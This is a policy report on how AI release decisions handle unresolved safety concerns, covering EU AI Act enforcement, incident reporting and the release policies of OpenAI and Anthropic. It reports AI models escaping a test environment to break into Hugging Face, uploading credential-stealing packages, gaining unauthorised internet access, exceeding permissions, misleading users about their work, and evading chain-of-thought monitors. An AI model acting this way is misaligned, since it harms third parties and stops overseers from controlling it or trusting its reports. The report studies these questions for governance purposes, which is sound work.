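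The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), while national authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act. The Commission could not use its enforcement powers during the rules' first year. Those powers began on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

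Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and information from a developer, and Article 92 lets it test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights and source code and to the computers that run it. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and the regulation doesn't limit it to that. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the testers are doing.

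Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled "where necessary and appropriate." The Commission can also request safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. An evaluator's finding that she cannot rule out serious harm might not meet that standard, but it would be a good reason to order an evaluation.

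Article 101 caps fines at 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could face a fine of 600 million euros, a much stronger incentive than the 1 million dollars per violation in SB 53.

The rules set few fixed deadlines, so how long a case takes depends largely on the Commission. It sets the time limit for access to a model and can extend it on request. It normally has to publish a call for applications to find experts, but it can save time by using a standing list or appointing members of the Act's scientific panel directly. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting measures. The Act's recitals, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, also give developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Under that article, a company gets at least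 ten working days to put its case before an authority acts, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

| Power | Time the rules require | Can it stop a model before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Commission sets the deadline | No, but it could reveal the concern |
| Evaluation | Commission sets the deadline for access | No, but it could settle the concern |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | At least 10 working days for the company's reply, unless urgent | Unclear for restriction; the other two apply after release |
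| Urgent interim measure | No minimum | Yes |
| Fine | At least 21 days for the company's reply | No |

### Could the Commission stop a launch?

Under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, the Commission may order urgent interim measures before it opens a case that could lead to a fine. These can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market." The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must find, on a first look at the evidence, that the company has infringed the Act.

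It is unclear how far this power extends to unreleased models. The Act's rules apply to companies that place models on the EU market, and the Institute for Law & AI says it is uncertain how they apply to models still in development. It reports one view that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, but that enforcement has to wait until launch. The wording of Article 5(3) suggests that enforcement could begin earlier, since an order to prevent a model from becoming available would be of little use after launch. A company could reply that a procedural regulation cannot extend the Act itself, and the EU's courts might have to decide.

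Even if the power does apply before launch, the Commission could use it in the invented case only if it heard about the time-outs by Wednesday and identified an infringement. A plan to launch without having assessed the risk might be an infringement, but the evaluator's doubt would not be. If the Commission did identify one, it could act without waiting ten working days. The order would keep the model off the EU market only, so the developer could still launch elsewhere. If the developer published the weights in another country, people in the EU could download them.

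The Commission can therefore order a company to hold a release, but the company does not have to wait for the Commission to respond before releasing a model. The EU's system resembles a duty to report combined with a power to issue emergency orders, in addition to the company's own promise to block the release.

By early October 2026, two months after its powers took effect, the Commission did not appear to have publicly announced a fine, a recall or an interim measure against a developer of a general-purpose model. It may also lack the staff to use these powers often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's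 safety unit. If the office is short of staff, a model report may go unread while the model is on sale.

### Incidents that the AI Office may not hear about

Incident reports give some evidence of whether officials learn of problems in time to act. Under the code, a company has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was the cause. California allows 15 days for most incidents and New York 72 hours.

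The reporting period starts only when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. A five-day deadline from that date would have ended on 25 July, 12 days after the attack ended.

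OpenAI reported this incident to the AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI argues that the Act may not have required it to. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular use, such as a medical device, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. Of the four categories, only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack. If property means physical objects, as the Institute thinks the definition suggests, a break-in that damages only data and software does not count as a serious incident.

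The Commission tried to fill this gap in its guidelines, which treat serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. The Institute finds this reading persuasive and thinks it covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, because the Commission's examples include a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. However, neither the guidelines nor the code binds companies or courts.

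A second gap concerns models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI said it did not intend to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so on a narrow reading the Act may not cover it. The Institute responds that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, was also involved. If one released model brings an incident under the Act, the company must also report the role of the others. An attack by internal models alone might still go unreported.

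In May 2026 OpenAI agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. The Institute suggests that uncertainty about the definition may partly explain why.

A portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was breached in June 2026. The Australian government learned of the breach on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach to the AI Office.

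Three incidents are too few to establish how often companies fail to report. All three happened before the Commission could impose fines, so companies may report more now. But the incidents are discouraging for anyone who relies on companies to report unresolved concerns. A company can decide that even a break-in, which has a date and a victim, falls outside the definition, and it can leave out an evaluator's doubt much more easily.

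The Institute recommends that the AI Office clarify that attacks by models count as incidents, as do near misses that show a material increase in risk. It also recommends extending reporting to internal models whose actions substantially affect the EU. To encourage reporting, the office could treat companies that report every incident as acting in good faith, or protect them from sanctions as aviation regulators do.

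### Reporting before anyone is hurt

A broader problem is that many reporting rules apply only after harm has occurred. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that a developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon, or discover that someone has stolen the weights, without ever learning what happened next. The harm occurs outside the developer's systems, and the people who could see it don't know about the model's part in it, so neither has enough information to make a report if a rule requires confirmed harm. They find this requirement in most of SB 53's incident categories and in nearly all of the AI Act's definition. The code does better on cybersecurity, since it makes the theft of weights reportable whether or not anyone has used them, but it has no such rule for help with a weapon.

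They propose a short list of events that a company would have to escalate immediately, even if no harm has occurred: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control over a model. The idea comes from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. They would also count near misses and assess small incidents together when they share a cause. For continuing harms with no clear beginning, such as psychological harm to chatbot users, they propose tolerance-based monitoring, in which companies would track how often the harm occurs and report an abnormal rise, much as banks do with fraud losses.

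The researchers tested their criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two led to a lower-level alert, and three were discarded. The test relied on the researchers' own judgments, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have classified some cases differently.

The remedy is of limited help in deciding whether to release a model, because its escalation rules apply once the model is in use, although Gomez and colleagues accept that tests may reveal these dangers before deployment. One of the three discarded cases also resembles an unresolved concern. Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, and nobody had confirmed whether AI had helped the accused, who already had a basic knowledge of toxicology.

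## OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back two of its most capable models in 2026. In August it slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model was able to attack well-defended computer systems on its own. It released the model four weeks later with restricted hacking abilities. In September it cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits set for it. In both cases OpenAI judged its own model, under rules that leave the final decision to its chief executive.

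### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's main rules are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) still cited the April 2025 version in late October 2026. The framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. Before release, a model that reaches High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

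Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as tests by outside experts. If the model has crossed one, the group also receives a report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

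The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. He or his designee also appoints the advisory group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who settles disagreements among them. The framework denies the advisers the power to "filibuster," so the chief executive can decide without waiting for them.

Above him is the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management, it named Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair and promised that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. Under the framework, the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California,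 made when it restructured in October 2025, also let the committee require extra safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release.

| Who | Power over a release | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends release, more tests or stronger safeguards | The chief executive can release without their advice |
| Chief executive or designate | Makes the final decision | The model stays unreleased |
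| Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | The chief executive's decision stands |

### Whether doubt alone blocks a release

OpenAI's process is fail-closed only in the narrow sense that a model can't be released without a decision. The person who makes that decision is also responsible for the company's revenue. In the hypothetical case, the advisers could ask for the evaluator's five-day test, but the chief executive could decide on Wednesday that the existing results were good enough and launch on Thursday. Only the board's committee could then stop him, and it would have to learn of the dispute and act within a day.

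The framework requires OpenAI to finish safeguards before releasing a model that it has concluded crossed a threshold, but has no equivalent rule for a model that may have crossed one. If a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, staff must start work on safeguards, but they don't have to finish before release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, partly fills this gap. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It also mentions, as an example of a safety margin, that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. But it doesn't commit the company to doing so again. So when an unresolved concern blocks a release at OpenAI, that is mainly the company's choice.

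Having two documents also complicates enforcement. OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document SB 53 requires it to follow, so breaching only the *Preparedness Framework* might not break the law. California's attorney general could respond that the *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how OpenAI decides on releases, and describes the two as jointly setting out the company's practices.

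The *Preparedness Framework* also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. These conditions are fairly demanding, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

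### GPT-6 Astra: from doubt to release in 27 days

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and advice from experts. A model is Critical if, given the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

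The *Preparedness Framework* has a fail-closed rule for this level, which requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had no model at this level and expected to update the framework before it had one. It had not done so when the doubt about Astra arose, and had to write the standard while the model was in development.

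OpenAI continued some work on Astra while it paused other research tasks. It had already tightened its controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and it reviewed its research tasks one by one to decide which could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Some training and testing of Astra met the new security requirements and went ahead, while "a significant number" of other tasks stayed paused until they did.

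Read literally, the framework might have required a complete halt. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical. For a model that OpenAI only forecasts will reach that level, the framework requires additional safeguards and extreme caution, but doesn't clearly require a halt. OpenAI could also answer that it had specified the controls by mid-August. Both answers are reasonable, but they leave OpenAI to decide how much work an unresolved concern should stop. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the delay as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks.

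One of the new controls is strictly fail-closed. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company has published no equivalent rule that would stop a release if a concern were still unresolved at the deadline.

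On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that further tests had established that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model had found unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In another test, it had combined flaws in a hardened operating system to gain greater privileges.

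Two days later OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported that it was reaching business customers and Pro subscribers by 4 September.

### What changed between the hold and the release

The evidence about Astra's abilities became more worrying during the hold. OpenAI suspected in early August that the model was Critical, and was convinced of it by September. The company could justify a release only with better safeguards and evidence about how the model behaved.

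OpenAI's most visible safeguard was to restrict what the public version would do. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* quotes OpenAI as saying that defenders could use the model to review and repair code, but that the model would refuse more advanced tasks, such as building a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers, an option the safety officer in the invented case also had.

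OpenAI also added checks that can interrupt the model while it works. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), they are meant to catch malicious users and a model acting without authorization. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the user may have to review a flagged action, but for developers who connect to the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the checks could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

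The evidence about behaviour included a new test based on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they were allowed to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48 percent of cases without its public version's safeguards, and that Astra did so in none.

The British government's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result when it tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), reported that the model completed an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks took place in a simulation and harmed no real system. The two sets of results rank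 the models in opposite order, though they don't contradict each other because the tasks differed. A score of zero on one company-designed test is therefore weak evidence that a model will stay within its limits elsewhere. The institute published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after the launch, although OpenAI may have known of them earlier.

OpenAI also released Astra with one safety concern unresolved. The company monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. In its safety overview for the model, OpenAI acknowledged that models of Astra's class could evade this monitoring under adversarial conditions, and that it was still investigating what this meant. It gave two reasons for not being more alarmed: the findings came largely from tests in which staff had told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra was less likely overall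 than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions.

The *Preparedness Framework* requires the case for a Critical model's safeguards to hold even if the model can undermine them. The detectors that inspect internal activity might make up for unreliable written reasoning, because they don't depend on it. The advisers and the chief executive judge whether they do, and OpenAI could release the model on that judgment while the investigation continued. OpenAI delayed Astra by weeks over a doubt about cybersecurity, but went ahead with the launch despite a doubt about one of the methods for supervising the model.

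### GPT-6.1 Astra: a refusal

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it. The Hungarian news site Origo, in *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), explains that OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. In tests it sometimes went too far, and on one task it tried to use a tool or service without proper permission. It was also more likely to mislead users about what it had and had not done.

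These two faults make each other worse. A user who gives a model access to email or company files can limit the damage from an unauthorized action if the model reports it honestly. If the model hides the action, the user may not know there is anything to undo.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had not reached the required level. OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure for that level, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether the company will apply the same standard to later models.

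No capability threshold clearly required this decision, since OpenAI had already released one model at the Critical level. The framework lists reliable instruction-following and a lack of deception among the possible arguments that a model is safe enough, but presents them only as examples and sets no pass mark. The tests had found a fault, and OpenAI refused the release because of it, so the concern wasn't unresolved in the way that the August concern about Astra was. The decision shows that the company will sometimes act on bad results, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if the results were unclear and the launch were three days away.

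On 20 September, the same month as the refusal, a research model in training used a misconfigured network service to get limited access to the internet. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on a safety statement that OpenAI published in November, the company then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

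OpenAI did release another 6.1 model, the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra, to all subscribers on several plans in late October. Help Net Security reports that Terra also meets the Critical cyber threshold and keeps the protections built for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says Terra is more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, to stay within scope and to admit what it could not do.

Origo reports that OpenAI may train the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra further and use it as the basis for later ones. On 17 November, 50 days after the news of the refusal, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. It is not clear whether OpenAI developed GPT-6.2 from the shelved model or gave any limited group access to GPT-6.1 Astra in the meantime.

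The delay left OpenAI without an update to its best model for about seven weeks while it was raising money and competing with Anthropic for business customers. But GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so the company lost only an improvement, not a whole generation. Refusing to release a model would test OpenAI's rules more if it had no recent model to sell.

OpenAI has since asked for rules that would also bind its competitors. Its 30 November proposal would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies do not suffer commercially. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that developers would first have to show that people can monitor a system's behaviour well enough. Such a rule would be fail-closed. Depending on who judged the evidence, it might have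 delayed GPT-6 Astra until OpenAI had finished investigating its chain-of-thought monitors.

### The GPT-4 test in India

An earlier case shows that a review body can fail because a model reaches users before the body has reviewed it. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review new models for major risks before their release. In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of Bing on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that he had heard the test used an unreleased version of GPT-4 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test involved any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that an early version of GPT-4 had produced some of the results. It also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it afterwards.

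The board was supposed to give its approval first, but nothing physically prevented Microsoft from running the model without it. A company that treats a launch as a small experiment may also not consider it a release. OpenAI's current framework reduces this second problem by covering every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally, and significant agents it uses only internally. The advisers decide unclear cases. A partner with its own copy of a model could still bypass the advisers unless it needed a technical key or a signed approval to switch the model on.

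### How companies' policies compare

OpenAI's rules are not unusually loose for the industry. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published an assessment of twelve AI companies' safety frameworks. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent.

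The researchers found that companies generally failed to specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development, one of the most common gaps. Most policies contain conditions for halting a release, according to METR, but a condition can be too vague for anyone to tell when a company has met it. The scores measure written policies, and a company can behave better or worse than its policy. OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra although its framework did not clearly require it to, and the India test went ahead despite a review process meant to check it.

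### One decision-maker or several

The case for giving someone else a veto rests on incentives. OpenAI's chief executive directly bears the consequences of a delay, while most of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. He or his designate chooses the advisers, can renew their terms and can overrule them. Even honest advisers may hesitate to oppose a launch for the third time in a year. The board's committee is more independent, but it has to intervene after management has made its decision, and most of its information comes from management.

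Defenders of a single decision-maker can argue that it acts faster and is easier to hold responsible. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra the day after it reached them, and it didn't need a committee's consent to pause work. If three bodies must agree to a release, each can assume the others have checked the difficult part, and after an accident each can blame the others. A body with a veto can also block a safe model by failing to meet, which is presumably why OpenAI denied its advisers the power to block a release by stalling.

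Suppose, as an invented example, that a chief executive wrongly approves 30 percent of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10 percent of safe ones. If a second person with the same error rates must also approve each release, and their mistakes are independent, 9 percent of dangerous models would be released and 19 percent of safe ones blocked. That is probably a good trade for a model that could cause thousands of deaths. The second veto helps less if both people rely on the same test report, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes. It is therefore most useful if its holder can order separate tests, as the British institute's results on Astra suggest.

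OpenAI could keep one accountable decision-maker and still close most of the gap. For models that have reached or may have reached the Critical level, the chief executive could propose a release and the board's committee would have to approve it in writing. The committee can already halt a release, but under this change no release could go ahead without its approval, so management would have to bring it the evidence before launch day. The committee would need its own technical staff to keep up, because between early September and mid-November 2026 OpenAI released at least three models that it rated Critical or that succeeded a model with that rating.

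## Anthropic's release policy from 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 before settling whether it could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to treat a model with that question unresolved as dangerous and protect it accordingly. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with one that rarely requires it to hold a model back. In November it still began holding back its new frontier models, for as long as it thinks necessary.

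### Claude Opus 4: assume the worst and release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when Opus 4 came out, describes the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic grouped these measures into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. One trigger for ASL-3 was a model's ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to someone with a basic technical education, such as a science degree.

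Anthropic had been able to show that its earlier models fell short of this threshold. It could not show this for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold either. The policy required Anthropic to treat such a model as if it had crossed, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards and released Opus 4 on 22 May, after ruling out a need for the next level, ASL-4.

Anthropic had outlined these safeguards in October 2024, in a plan with four layers. Access controls adjust the restrictions to the user, so that a vetted safety tester can do more than an anonymous customer. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, check requests and answers while the main model is writing and can interrupt it. Slower monitoring reviews conversations afterwards. Finally, Anthropic patches jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) when someone finds them. The plan also included security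 controls against theft of the model's weights.

This is a third response to doubt, besides holding the release and reporting the concern. The developer has to establish how well the safeguards work instead of settling whether the model is dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 40 percent chance of being able to give an attacker serious help, and that the safeguards fail against one determined attacker in 20. The chance that such an attacker gets serious help is then 2 percent. More tests of the model could move that figure to zero or to 5 percent, but a developer who accepts a 5 percent chance has no reason to wait for them. If the safeguards actually fail against one attacker in two, however, the chance is 20 percent, and tests of the model alone would not reveal it.

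The precaution therefore addresses the concern if the safeguards have been tested on the assumption that the worst suspicion is true, and would be good enough in that case. The developer also needs an upper limit on how dangerous the model might be, which Anthropic had for Opus 4 because it had ruled out ASL-4. In the invented case at the start of this report, the company could assume that all five break-in attempts that timed out would have succeeded, switch on filters against cyberattacks and launch on Thursday, and Saturday's result would matter much less.

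In other situations, the precaution avoids the question without resolving it. Filters aimed at users do little when the concern is that the model itself may deceive its developer or exceed its instructions, and they do nothing once a developer has published the weights. A developer also cannot apply the safeguards for a higher level before it has worked out what they are, which was OpenAI's difficulty with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026.

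Anthropic also decided what ASL-3 required. Version 2.2 of its policy took effect eight days before the release of Opus 4 and narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, probably through a jailbreak, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk. That is plausible, but Anthropic was still revising the safeguards for crossing a threshold just before it treated a model as having crossed it.

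By February 2026 it had become hard to rule out that a model had crossed a second threshold, for the ability to automate AI research. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that reaching this conclusion required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like." As a precaution, Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

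### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's old policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment, citing a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

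The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It makes no unconditional promise to follow the recommendations. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out when the company commits to delay:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
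- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

A highly capable model is one that Anthropic has concluded could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that has probably helped double the pace of AI progress. The definition excludes a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections for such models regardless of what competitors do, but neither commitment to delay would apply to them.

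The rewrite also reversed how the policy treats uncertainty. In 2025, if Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had to act as though the model had. Under the new appendix, a commitment applies only once Anthropic has both concluded that the model is highly capable and obtained clear or strong evidence about its competitors. The company acknowledges that it will often lack that evidence. If it is unsure on either point, it may still delay a model but has not promised to.

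Critics replied that the original promise had read as unconditional, and that if Anthropic had meant it to depend on competitors, it could have said so in 2023. They also doubted that voluntary reports would stop a company from training and releasing more powerful models, which is what it most wants to do.

Much of this dispute depends on whether a pause by one company lowers the total risk. If a rival already sells an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, holding back a safer one may achieve little. But a leading company's releases also push its rivals to move faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field." The second commitment is a reasonable attempt at conditional cooperation, but one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. If every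 developer adopted the same terms, each could cite another as its reason for going ahead.

### Who signs off

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report on its public models and its riskier internal ones. In it, Anthropic describes the dangers and safeguards and explains why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The company's experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may develop or release.

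They approve the report before sharing it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. For the board and the trustees, this is report-based escalation. It becomes fail-closed only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. The board and the Trust must then both approve the report. The officer would presumably judge whether the case depends heavily enough on that argument, since the officer's duties include interpreting the policy.

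This approval applies to a report, and not every release comes with one. When Anthropic releases a model it considers significantly more capable than earlier ones, it must publish a separate analysis, but the policy does not require the board or the Trust to approve it first. In the invented case, the chief executive and the officer could read the evaluator's findings on Wednesday and launch on Thursday, and the trustees might hear of it at their next briefing.

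Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model previously met the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a team backed by experts, but now it must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

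Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, appears to be the most recent. In it, Anthropic clarified that the threshold for automated research requires AI progress as a whole to speed up. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were contributing a great deal but progress was slowing for other reasons. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Anthropic does not appear to have declared the threshold crossed. Both positions could be right, because "drastically faster" need not mean twice as fast, but Anthropic measures the speedup itself.

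### Mythos and the November releases

Anthropic has sometimes been more cautious than its policy required. It withheld Mythos, one of its two most advanced lines of models, from general release for part of 2026. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October that the company had held Mythos back for four months, and cited this to defend its "race to the top," the strategy of raising the industry's safety standards by leading it.

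The claim is hard to assess from outside because only Anthropic knows when Mythos was otherwise ready to sell. A company can count a hold from the end of training, the first satisfactory test, or the date its sales team had hoped for. Anthropic also did not choose all the restrictions on its models that year, since the US Commerce Department issued an order in June. Zvi similarly thinks Anthropic's record includes costly decisions that were right, others that were wrong, and some that circumstances forced in ways outsiders could not easily see.

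On 9 November, two months after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The releases were consistent with his essay, which used pacing to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm that they are safe, without halting progress. On 19 November the company's shares began trading on Nasdaq. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models.

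### The hold of 30 November

Scripps News reports that the hold is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* says Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the hold will last until Anthropic becomes better at flagging misuse. None of these accounts gives a test score or date for lifting the hold, or names the person who has to be satisfied first.

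With Opus 4, Anthropic was unsure what the model could do but trusted its safeguards, so it could release the model with them in place. In November 2026, the safeguards were in doubt. A developer in that position cannot simply assume the worst about its model and release it with safeguards, because that approach depends on the safeguards working.

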